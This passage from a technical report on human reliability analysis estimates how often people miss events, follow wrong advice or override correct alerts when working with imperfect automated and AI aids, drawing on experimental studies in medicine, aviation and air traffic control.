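These slopes show that alerts and silences need separate adjustments. An aid with excellent overall reliability can produce mostly false alerts when real events are rare. The sepsis model described earlier was right on only 12% of its alerts. An analyst who borrowed a commission HEP from an experiment in which half the alerts were right would use the slope to lower it by about 28 points for that model.

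A straight line is a poor guide near 100% reliability, however. Schuler describes a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which unchecked compliance fell by about 25% when the share of correct alerts dropped from 90% to 70%. Reliance on silences fell by the same amount when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. Gérard and Manzey suggested that people try especially hard to avoid omission errors. Another possible explanation is that people respond to the proportional increase in the aid's errors. The share of wrong alerts tripled and the share of wrong silences rose 3.5-fold, so the two increases were about equally large.

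The choice of scale matters a lot for a good aid. On Schuler's slope, going from 98% to 99.9% correct silences raises reliance by less than 2 points. But the same change makes wrong silences 20 times rarer, which could change behavior much more if people respond to ratios. The studies do not settle which scale is right, because few of them tested aids that good.

### The 70% level

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed experiments on imperfect diagnostic aids and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than no aid. Designers have often treated this figure as a minimum standard. The estimate's standard error was 14 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 43% to 97%, so the figure can hardly serve as a standard for any particular aid.

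There is also no reason to expect one level for all tasks. If people err at rate u without the aid, a when it is right and b when it is wrong, the aid breaks even at a reliability of

r = (b − u) / (b − a)

The break-even level was 83% in the icing experiment and about 80% in the simulated life-support plant. It is lower for a task that people do badly on their own, because u is high.

The 70% level concerns overall performance, so an analyst should still allow for commission errors with aids below it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people may continue to depend on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better by ignoring it.

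Schuler found that people switched from mostly checking to mostly following the aid without checking when about 70% of alerts, or 60% of silences, were correct. Schuler takes the similarity between this threshold and Wickens and Dixon's 70% as a sign that people check when they should. But the interval around Wickens and Dixon's figure is so wide that many other thresholds would also have agreed with it.

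### One failure in a session

In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a session, and more participants caught the failure when it came early than when it came late. A single-failure experiment is closer to real operation than one with dozens of failures, but it cannot show whether people miss the failure because failures are rare or because they have never seen one.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey separated the two in *Misuse of automation* (2010). Students followed a wrong diagnosis far less often if they had already seen one. This is the first-failure effect, in which people perform worse on the first failure they meet than on later ones. The paper uses the same data as Manzey's second plant experiment, so an analyst should not count both.

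The rates are 0.20 for a first failure and 0.05 for a second, but the second has an interval of 0.01 to 0.15, and by an exact test a gap this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference, and students followed the wrong diagnosis less often after 20 correct ones than after five, the opposite of what we would expect if their trust had been growing.

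After an early failure, students needed about 20 correct diagnoses before they trusted the aid as much as they had at the start, but their checking did not decline as their trust returned. Over the session, they completed 97.4% of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure. An analyst who relied on a trust questionnaire could therefore conclude that the failure no longer affected behavior when it still did. The session took about two hours, so it is not known whether the extra checking would last for months.

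### When seeing a failure does not help

Other experiments did not show a first-failure effect. Choudhury's participants accepted later wrong recommendations at least as often as the first, despite feedback after every case. In the 1993 experiment, participants whose automation had constant reliability kept missing most of its failures, even after many had occurred.

One difference is that people don't always find out about their errors. In Reichenbach's plant, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, but someone who misses a fault on an automated gauge may never learn of it, and so never gain the experience that would make them more careful. Another difference is that Reichenbach's students could use what they learned because they knew how to check a diagnosis, whereas many of Choudhury's participants may not have been able to judge the recommendations at all.

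For a system where seeing a failure does help, the HEP depends on how many failures each person will recognize over their time with the aid. If the expected number is k and failures arrive at random,

share of failures that are someone's first = (1 − e^(−k)) / k

If people recognize an average of 0.5 failures each, 79% of failures are a person's first, and Reichenbach's two rates give an average HEP of 0.17. If they recognize an average of five each, only 20% are a person's first, and the average HEP is 0.08.

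Laboratory sessions often have a much larger k than real work. In the mammography study with 12 wrong suggestions in 40, at least 11 of the 12 came after the reader had already seen one in that session. In an experiment by Schuler, 125 students searched drone images for people while doing a tracking task, with an aid that was wrong on 30% to 38% of the trials. They got feedback after every trial and adjusted their responses to alerts and to silences separately. At that failure rate, a student has a 95% chance of meeting a failure within about eight trials. If an aid fails once in 1,000 cases, reaching the same chance takes about 3,000 cases, or 60 working days at 50 cases a day.

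In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) raises the same concern about AI tools that help nuclear regulators review safety documents. Reviewers may learn over months that checking a tool with 95% accuracy is usually unnecessary, and the tool's most consequential errors may come after that. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from such reviews is limited because few regulators use these tools yet.

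### When the events themselves are rare

People miss a larger share of events when the events are rare, and this effect is separate from that of the rarity of the aid's failures. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search without an aid for tools in artificial images resembling X-rayed luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did and 30% when one in 100 did.

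The effect also occurs in professionals. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Researchers almost always enrich their case sets, because a realistic set of 1,000 screening mammograms would contain only a few cancers. Enrichment makes a laboratory omission HEP too low. It can make the commission HEP for false alerts too high, because events are rarer in practice, so a larger share of alerts are false and people should be less willing to act on them.

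Suppose an ideal user has an aid that detects 90% of events, with everything else as in the table above. If events fall from 10% of cases to 1%, the omission HEP rises from 0.53 to 0.90 and the commission HEP falls from 0.69 to 0.24. Real people probably shift less, as the signal detection experiments suggest, but an analyst who applied the same "rarity multiplier" to both HEPs would still move one of them in the wrong direction.

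### Does it matter how much the aid does?

An aid may only show that something is wrong, or it may also diagnose the problem, recommend an action and carry it out. Each added function raises the degree of automation. People who no longer choose the action themselves may be less likely to notice when it is wrong.

An experiment that Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman published in 2007 supports this. Participants made simulated military targeting decisions with aids that were right 60% or 80% of the time. Their accuracy was 89% without an aid and 70% when the aid's advice was wrong. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid was usually reliable and gave a specific recommendation. As with the mammogram categories, the error rate of 0.30 after wrong advice is only an upper limit on the commission HEP.

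Other experiments gave different results. In the plant studied by Manzey and colleagues, the commission rate was slightly higher when the aid also recommended actions, but lowest when it carried them out too. These groups were too small to rule out a substantial effect. The 95% interval for the effect of adding recommendations runs from about 30 percentage points lower to 44 higher. Manzey and colleagues also describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others in which people with the most automated aid spent more time checking it. That aid acted unless the person vetoed it within a fixed time, so differences in time pressure may explain the result.

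A meta-analysis of 18 experiments provides the broadest evidence that more automation helps as long as it works and hurts when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder, in their 2020 paper *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where "DOA" stands for degree of automation. Three of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis.

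The meta-analysis measured the pattern with Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1:

| What the experiments measured | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

The tests of the two negative correlations were one-sided, and neither would have reached the usual 5% level in a two-sided test.

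The correlation with manual performance after a breakdown was far stronger, at −0.90, in experiments that compared aids that only analyze information with aids that also choose actions. This correlation is the main evidence for a critical boundary between the two kinds of aid, but it comes from only two of the six experiments in that comparison. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1, and both experiments came from Manzey's group in Berlin.

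These correlations cannot be used to adjust a commission HEP, for two reasons. The rankings show only whether one condition was significantly worse than another, not how much worse. Also, performing poorly when taking over a task after a breakdown is a different failure from following wrong advice. In Manzey's plant, students who had used the most automated aid controlled oxygen by hand slightly worse after it was switched off than before they used it, while the other students improved. Yet the students with the most automated aid had the lowest commission rate of the three groups. The meta-analysis counted omission and commission errors as signs of poor awareness, but it combined them with questionnaires and other measures.

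Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test. In a response to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that anyone can use experimental data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. If they are right, an HEP from a student experiment is of little use for a control room, even after every adjustment in this section.

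A null result in one simulator is not enough to establish that. But since the experiments with students gave conflicting results, it is a good reason not to raise an HEP for professional operators merely because their aid recommends actions.

### Carrying a laboratory rate into service

The adjustments depend on how the laboratory session differed from the real system:

| In the laboratory, compared with service | Omission HEP | Commission HEP |
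|---|---|---|
| Silences were wrong more often | Raise | Leave |
| Alerts or recommendations were wrong more often | Leave | Raise |
| Alerts or recommendations were wrong less often | Leave | Lower |
| People saw and recognized more failures | Raise | Raise |
| Real events were more common | Raise | Lower for false alerts |
| People had used the aid for less time | Raise for monitoring tasks | Leave |
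| The aid did less of the task | Leave | Leave |

Several rows can describe the same difference. For example, if real events are rarer in service, a larger share of alerts will be false. An analyst who lowers the commission HEP once for the rarity and again for the false alerts will count the same effect twice.

If the aid in service chooses or carries out actions, the risk model needs a separate human failure event for failing to take over manually when the aid breaks down. The evidence that a higher degree of automation makes this failure more likely is better than the evidence about commission errors.

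When adjusting an HEP, it is safer to multiply the odds, HEP / (1 − HEP), than the HEP itself, because the adjusted HEP then cannot exceed 1. In Evans's mammography study, the odds of missing a cancer were about three times as high in normal screening as in the enriched session. Tripling the odds for Taib's readers, who also worked with an enriched set, raises their omission rate from 0.61 to about 0.82. Evans's radiologists had no AI, so 0.82 is better used as one end of a range than as the best estimate.

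The uncertainty interval has to cover more than the sampling error in one experiment. Manzey's group obtained commission rates from 0.20 to 0.75 in four experiments that used much the same simulated plant. A rough 95% prediction interval for a further experiment, calculated from the spread of the odds, is about 0.06 to 0.86, and even this is probably too narrow because it is based on only four results. An analyst who applies a rate to a different task, with different people and a rarer failure, can hardly justify a narrower interval without data from the new system.

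This spread is one reason researchers have not agreed on a multiplier for reliability or rarity. Most experiments also change several conditions at once, since a less reliable aid gives people more failures to learn from in the same session. The effect also depends on how much effort a check takes, which can differ between workplaces that use the same aid.

Before refining the estimate, an analyst can run the risk model with the HEP set to 1. If the aid fails so rarely that the risk is acceptable even when nobody catches the failures, the exact HEP does not matter. If the risk is acceptable only with an HEP of 0.3 or less, the operator needs to test its own staff with unexpected failures, because the laboratory evidence is too weak to support that figure for a highly reliable aid.

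## Whether expertise and training lower the probabilities

An "experienced" operator may be good at the task, may have used the aid for years, or may have seen it fail, and one kind of experience does not imply the others. A radiologist with 20 years of practice can be new to an AI tool that a junior colleague uses every day, and perhaps neither has seen it make a mistake. An analyst has to know which kind of experience the staff have before lowering an HEP because of it.

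### Skill at the task

Skilled people usually make fewer errors than novices after receiving wrong advice. The odds ratio in this table is the more skilled group's odds of error divided by the less skilled group's, so a value below 1 means the more skilled group had lower odds of error.

| People compared | Error rate, less skilled | Error rate, more skilled | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student and qualified radiographers | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
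| Online participants and tutors | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Inexperienced and very experienced aneurysm readers | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The radiographers' rates come from *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, and the aneurysm readers were described earlier. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on tutoring decisions for which they saw only the AI's label. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the accuracy of the mammogram readers, for whom the odds ratio is about 0.30. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the odds ratio for senior compared with junior residents is 0.09, which would reduce an HEP of 0.50 to 0.08. But that study had only 20 residents, who worked from written descriptions instead of images.

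Skilled people may do better because they make fewer errors on their own or because they defer less to the aid. The radiographers' results give a rough estimate of how much each contributes. On the examinations the AI got wrong, students' error rate rose from 0.41 before any feedback to 0.51 after it, and qualified radiographers' from 0.31 to 0.36. The deference formula used for the online experiments gives a deference rate of 0.16 for students and 0.06 for qualified radiographers. If the students had read as well as the qualified radiographers but deferred as often as before, their error rate after feedback would have been 0.43. About half of the 15-point gap between the groups after feedback comes from the qualified radiographers' better reading and half from their lower deference. This estimate is only illustrative, because the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

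The tutors seem to have done better because they deferred less to the AI, since they did not differ significantly from the online participants on the same questions without AI suggestions. But the two groups also did not differ significantly when the AI supplied written reasoning, so tutors may find a well-argued mistake as convincing as anyone else does.

### When skill does not help

To catch an event that the aid missed, a person has to examine the evidence in time and recognize what it shows. If g is the chance that they examine it and k is the chance that they then recognize the event,

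HEP(omission) = 1 − g × k

Skill at the task mainly raises k. In Skitka's first experiment, k was at least 0.97, because students without the aid missed only 3% of the critical events. The omission rate of 0.41 with the aid implies a g of about 0.61, so even perfect recognition would lower the rate only to 0.39. A hypothetical radiologist who examines every image but recognizes only 60% of tumors would have almost the same omission rate, 0.40, but training that raised k to 0.90 would cut it to 0.10.

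This may be why flying experience does not protect people who monitor automated gauges. In 1998 Indramani Singh and colleagues tested pilots as well as non-pilots on the multitask flight simulation, and the pilots also missed failures when the automation's reliability was constant. Almost anyone can see that a pointer has left the center of its scale, so a pilot's skill could add little. Up to 60 minutes of extra practice did not reduce missed failures either.

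Skill could also raise g, since someone who can track a target with little effort has attention to spare. These results suggest that people do not reliably use that attention to check the automation.

### Familiarity with AI and with the aid

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether knowing more about AI changes how people use its advice. They had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from brief views that were partly or fully obscured. After most answers, an AI or a human analyst made a recommendation, and respondents could change their answer. The predicted probability of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

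The fall to 16% is weak evidence of a lower commission HEP. The rate combines right and wrong advice, so people with the most background may have rejected more of both. Few respondents were near the top of the scale, as the average score was 0.23 and the highest was 0.86. However, among respondents who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. If this result holds up, those with more background were better at telling good advice from bad.

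Respondents who got all five practice aircraft right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, and guessing alone would give 2.5. Most of the high scorers were therefore probably lucky rather than skilled, and the feedback made them more confident.

General use of AI made little difference in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), where overreliance was between 27% and 30% however often participants used AI.

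Neither study followed people who had worked with one aid for years. The closest evidence is Bailey's finding that monitoring deteriorated as people gained experience with highly reliable systems. An analyst should therefore not lower an HEP because the operator has used the aid for a long time, and may have reason to raise the omission HEP for monitoring tasks.

### Teaching people about the two errors

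Skitka's experiment comparing students working alone with students in pairs also compared three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and another that they must. A third group was told to check and was also taught about omission errors, commission errors and how to prevent them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

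| Training | Commission errors out of six | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 | 0.64 |
| Told they must check | 3.31 | 0.55 |
| Told they must check, and taught about the errors | 2.59 | 0.43 |

The course on errors cut the commission rate by 0.21 compared with the usual training. If each group contained 32 pairs or individuals, the published standard deviations give a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.35 for this reduction. The "Verify" prompt had no significant effect.

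The evidence for an effect of training is weaker than the published test suggests. Skitka reports a test statistic (F) of 12.80, but the means and standard deviations imply about 3.8, which is still significant (p ≈ 0.03). The 12.80 may be a reporting slip, because it is close to the variance between groups, an intermediate quantity in the calculation.

Skitka also reports that the students who took the course did significantly better than those who only had to check. But by the same calculation, the difference is 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.28, so it could be due to chance. This comparison is the relevant one for a workplace that already requires staff to verify the aid's advice, because it isolates what the explanation adds to the order to check.

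Neither the training nor the prompt significantly changed omissions. The journal article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick likewise states that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A 1998 conference abstract reports the reverse, that training reduced omissions, but it is probably wrong because the full report and the journal article agree.

The experiment could have failed to detect a real reduction in omissions. With 32 pairs or individuals per group and so much variation between them, it had at best about an even chance of detecting a halving of the omission rate. But training could plausibly work better on commission errors, because a wrong directive gives people something specific to check at the moment when checking would help. To avoid omissions, they have to keep looking at the gauges unprompted while doing other tasks.

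### Letting people see the aid fail

Another kind of training exposes people to the aid's failures. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried this with 24 people in the simulated life-support plant. Some encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while others only learned that the aid could be wrong. The first group later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly.

The effect of exposure on commission errors was unclear because only five of the 24 participants followed the wrong diagnosis in the test. With groups of 12, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all five had been in the group without exposure. More checking should prevent some errors, but in Manzey's later experiments many students opened every necessary reading and still followed the aid.

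The Reichenbach experiment gives a better estimate. Its commission rates were 0.20 for a first failure and 0.05 for a second, an odds ratio of about 0.19 (interval 0.04 to 0.9). However, the first failure occurred during the session, not as a planned exercise in a training course.

The training also has to include the kind of failure that leads to the error it is meant to reduce. In Bahner's other experiment, seeing an alarm miss faults reduced only omission errors. A course that demonstrates only wrong diagnoses may similarly have little effect on omission errors, though these experiments did not test that.

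### Courses in AI literacy

Courses on how AI works and where it fails are now commonly recommended, but the trials so far give little reason to lower a human error probability. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases when all the advice was unmodified, and in 76.1% when half the cases came with wrong advice.

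If both groups did equally well on the cases with unmodified advice, accuracy on the cases with wrong advice was about 62%, an error rate of 0.38. The trial's adjusted difference of 18.3 points implies a higher rate, about 0.46. As with the mammogram categories, both rates are upper limits on the commission HEP. The trial shows that trained physicians are still vulnerable, but it cannot show whether the course helped because it had no untrained group.

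*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* describes an experiment that tested a brief course. Students who took it accepted wrong suggestions (commission errors) about as often as those who didn't, and ignored more correct ones (override errors). The acceptance rate for wrong suggestions was 52.1%, according to a summary of the results by the company OwnYourAI.

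Warnings were more effective in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In three experiments set in a medical context, warning people about AI errors reduced the influence of a biased AI on their decisions. Differences in how specific the warnings are may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Even with a warning, 43% of the aided students in Manzey's first experiment followed the wrong diagnosis.

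A higher score on an AI-literacy test is poor evidence of a lower HEP. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who had role-played a language model scored 55.2 on an AI-literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for a control group. But the groups did not differ significantly on the items about recognizing AI persuasion or its influence. To find out whether a course reduces commission errors, a hospital has to show staff wrong advice and count how often they follow it.

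### Accountability

People might check more carefully if they expect to be held accountable for the result. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this in the 1998 experiment with 25 airline pilots by varying how accountable the pilots were for their performance. The manipulation had no significant effect. However, pilots who said afterward that they had felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation had checked it more often and made fewer errors.

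This second result is weaker evidence, because the experimenters did not assign which pilots felt accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, and pilots who have just caught several failures may be more willing to claim responsibility. The researchers also found the pattern only by searching the data afterward. It probably concerns omissions, since every pilot who received the false fire message shut the engine down.

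Skitka's first student experiment has a similar pattern and the same weakness. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66).

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Professionals may already feel accountable, which would leave less room for improvement. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a new signature or sign-off rule will lower the HEP for pilots or doctors.

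### How much reduction to credit

The evidence supports different adjustments for the two errors:

| What the operator can show | Omission HEP | Commission HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Greater skill at the task | Recalculate with the skilled staff's unaided baseline; no credit if the event is easy to recognize | Recalculate with the skilled staff's unaided baseline |
| Long use of the aid | None | None |
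| A course explaining both errors, with an order to check | None | Multiply the odds by about 0.4 (0.2 to 0.75) |
| The same kind of failure seen before | Some reduction, size unknown | Multiply the odds by about 0.2 (0.04 to 0.9) |
| General AI-literacy course | None | None |
| Accountability rule, "Verify" prompt or second person | None | None |

"None" means that the evidence does not justify a reduction, not that the measure never works. The intervals cover only the sampling error in one experiment with students, so a cautious analyst would use a value near the upper end. For a commission HEP of 0.50, the course on errors would lower the HEP to 0.29 if the odds of error are multiplied by the central value of 0.4, and to 0.43 with the cautious value of 0.75. If staff already have orders to verify every recommendation, even the cautious reduction is doubtful, because the explanation had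 no clear effect beyond that of the order.

An analyst should not multiply the credit for the course by the credit for seeing a failure, since both may work by making people check more. If the analyst has already adjusted an HEP for how many failures people see in service, they should not count that experience again as training.

Skitka tested the students right after training, and Reichenbach within a single session, so neither result justifies a credit that lasts for months. Suppose that an annual course lowers the commission HEP from 0.50 to 0.30, but the effect disappears after one month. The average over the year is

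(1/12) × 0.30 + (11/12) × 0.50 = 0.48

*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (2026), a randomized trial registered in August 2026, will test whether such training transfers to new tasks and may provide evidence on wider and more lasting effects. Until such evidence exists, an operator who wants to claim credit for training over a longer period has to retest staff with unexpected failures at the end of that period. If each person faces one failure, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in error probability from 0.50 to 0.30 requires about 90 trained and 90 untrained people.

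## Overriding correct alerts

People who distrust an aid make fewer omission and commission errors, but they also reject more of its correct output. The probability of this third error is

HEP(override) = P(person rejects or ignores the output | the output is correct)

One opportunity is one correct alert or recommendation shown to one person.

A person can miss an event that the aid flagged as well as one that it did not, so a risk model needs both terms:

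P(miss | real event) = P(aid silent) × HEP(omission) + P(aid alerts) × HEP(override)

In an invented example, an aid flags 90% of real events, and a training course makes its users more suspicious of it. Out of 1,000 real events, they miss:

| | Omission HEP | Override HEP | Missed after silence | Missed after an alert | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 0.60 | 0.07 | 60 | 63 | 123 |
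| After the course | 0.40 | 0.15 | 40 | 135 | 175 |

Under a model without override errors, the course would appear to prevent a third of the misses, even though total misses rose by 42%. Commission errors create the same problem, because an operator who always ignores the aid never follows its wrong advice.

Overriding a correct alert can be as deadly as an omission or commission error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the US warship Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

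### Why the raw override rate misleads

Hospitals often report the percentage of prescribing alerts that their doctors override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which this rate ranged from 46% to 96%. These rates cannot serve as HEPs because they include overrides of incorrect alerts, which doctors ought to override. For example, if 7% of alerts were correct, a doctor who made no errors would override the other 93%.

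Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, provide the counts needed to separate the two kinds of override. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse checked 382 alerts from a Seoul emergency department against the patients' records:

| | Followed | Overrode | Response unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant to the patient (28) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert not relevant (354) | 8 | 340 | 6 |

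- raw override rate: 355 / 382 = 0.93
- share of overrides that were appropriate: 340 / 355 = 0.96
- HEP(override): 15 / 28 = 0.54 (exact 95% interval 0.34 to 0.72)
- HEP(commission): 8 / 354 = 0.02, or 0.04 if doctors followed the six unclear alerts

The doctors were right to override nearly all the alerts that they overrode, yet they also overrode about half of the alerts that mattered.

The 0.54 is fragile because it is based on only 28 relevant alerts, and the reviewers agreed only moderately on relevance (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If ten of the 15 alerts counted as wrongly overridden were irrelevant, the HEP would be 5 / 18, or 0.28. The researchers also chose 20 medication alerts that doctors often overrode. The alerts appeared as a line of text that required no response, so some doctors may never have read them. The HEP includes such cases, but it might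 differ for pop-up alerts.

Computer logs can undercount overrides. The logs listed 182 of the 382 alerts as not overridden, but after at least 155 of these, the doctor entered the same prescription again within 48 hours.

### Estimating the HEP when reviewers checked only the overrides

Most reviews judge only the alerts that doctors overrode, so they do not count the correct alerts that doctors followed. If R is the raw override rate, i the share of overrides that were inappropriate, and a the share of followed alerts that were correct, then

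HEP(override) = R × i / (R × i + (1 − R) × a)

Since a cannot exceed 1, setting it to 1 gives a lower limit.

*Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 alerts about drugs and kidney function. Doctors overrode 78% of them, and reviewers found 85 of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary care staff overrode 60% of drug-interaction alerts, and 338 of 496 sampled overrides were appropriate.

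| Alerts | Raw override rate | Share of overrides that were inappropriate | Override HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department, Seoul | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Kidney function | 0.78 | 0.71 | at least 0.72 |
| Drug interactions | 0.60 | 0.32 | at least 0.32 |

The Seoul doctors had the highest raw rate, but the doctors who received kidney alerts probably had the highest HEP. The limits assume that the sampled overrides were typical, which is doubtful for the drug-interaction alerts because the researchers sampled the 62 prescribers who overrode most often.

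An override can be appropriate even when the alert was correct. Poly and colleagues list "will monitor" among the most common reasons that doctors gave for overriding alerts, and reviewers often accepted it. A doctor who does monitor the patient has dealt with a real hazard in another way, so the function in the risk model has not failed. The analyst should confirm that the monitoring took place.

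An analyst should also not use another hospital's share of appropriate overrides, because for kidney alerts alone that share ranged from 27% to 87.5% across the studies in the review. Five of the 23 studies examined harm to patients, and all five found more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

### Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

Designers usually set alarm thresholds low so that few events go unreported, and as Wiczorek and Meyer explain, most alarms are then false. As a result, people may react slowly to true alarms or ignore them, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect.

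*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports an experiment in which false alarms had only a small effect on responses to true ones. Students tracked a target while checking a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. One group's aid gave 40 true alarms and 32 false ones. These students ignored 7% of the true alarms, compared with 4% among students whose aid was always right, and followed 35% of the false ones. They had at least 18 seconds to respond and learned after every trial whether they had been correct, which made it easier to keep responding to true alarms. But their tracking suffered even while the aid was silent, which suggests that they were checking the gauge without an alarm to prompt them.

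False alarms are often more noticeable than misses, which could explain why they change behavior. Jackson and colleagues made the two kinds of error equally noticeable in a drone-monitoring experiment, and their 68 participants still complied less with the aid prone to false alarms than with the one prone to misses. Trust fell by similar amounts with both aids, so trust ratings could not have been used to predict which error participants were more likely to make. Lower compliance alone does not establish a higher override HEP, because people who comply less may be rejecting more false alerts, more true ones, or both.

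*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites conflicting results from driving-simulator experiments. Drivers complied less with warnings prone to false alarms in some experiments, but in others their compliance hardly changed with the false-alarm rate.

Air traffic controllers receive many unnecessary alerts. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were unnecessary at US en-route centers, which handle traffic between airports. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar tracks to study how controllers responded to 495 conflict alerts, 45% of them false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that these were true alerts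 or that controllers responded more slowly.

The controllers had often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded. They were watching the traffic themselves, so false alerts did not deprive them of their main source of information. An alert that sounds after the controller has acted is not an opportunity for an override error, so counting it as one would distort the HEP. The evidence is limited because the comparison covers only five facilities, according to the conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*.

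Extreme false-alarm rates make the HEP almost impossible to measure in service. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system to be false. The other two alerts were the only opportunities for an override error in eleven months of operation.

### West Point cadets and the public

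Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, the aircraft-identification task that Horowitz and Kahn had used with the public. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The published rates cover the easier trials, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice:

| | Cadets | Public |
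|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, but rejected correct advice at about the same rate as the public.

None of these percentages is an HEP, because both rows use the same denominator. Each participant had five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have had about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The 516 trials therefore seem to include both right and wrong advice. When Kahn and colleagues analyzed only the trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates of following it were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

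The rejection rates may also be too high. Participants answered before seeing the advice, and the researchers counted advice as followed only if a participant switched to it. Judging by the number of trials, the researchers may have counted participants who already had the right answer as rejecting correct advice.

If half of the advice was correct and first answers were as accurate as in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), the corrected override rate would be roughly 0.5 for cadets and 0.8 for the public. These figures are too speculative for a risk model, but they leave open whether the two groups rejected correct advice equally often.

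The cadets did respond to information about the adviser's quality. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser, whether human or AI, had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% of the time when testing was supposedly unfinished. The public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%.

Military training may explain the cadets' lower commission rate, but the study cannot establish this because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were volunteers who had done much better during practice. The experiment did not test omission errors. It also could not distinguish people who distrusted the AI from people who were confident in their own answer.

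### The trade-off between commission and override

Signal detection theory predicts that making people doubt an aid will reduce commission errors but increase overrides of correct advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured both in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, with 400 online participants. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw a language model's advice and answered again.

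Some participants saw the plain advice. Others saw it with a disclaimer telling them to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer removed so that they had to work it out from the reasoning. The rates below cover only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, any movement toward the model's estimate counts as following the advice.

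| Advice | Logic: commission | Logic: override | Jars: commission | Jars: override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Disclaimer | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
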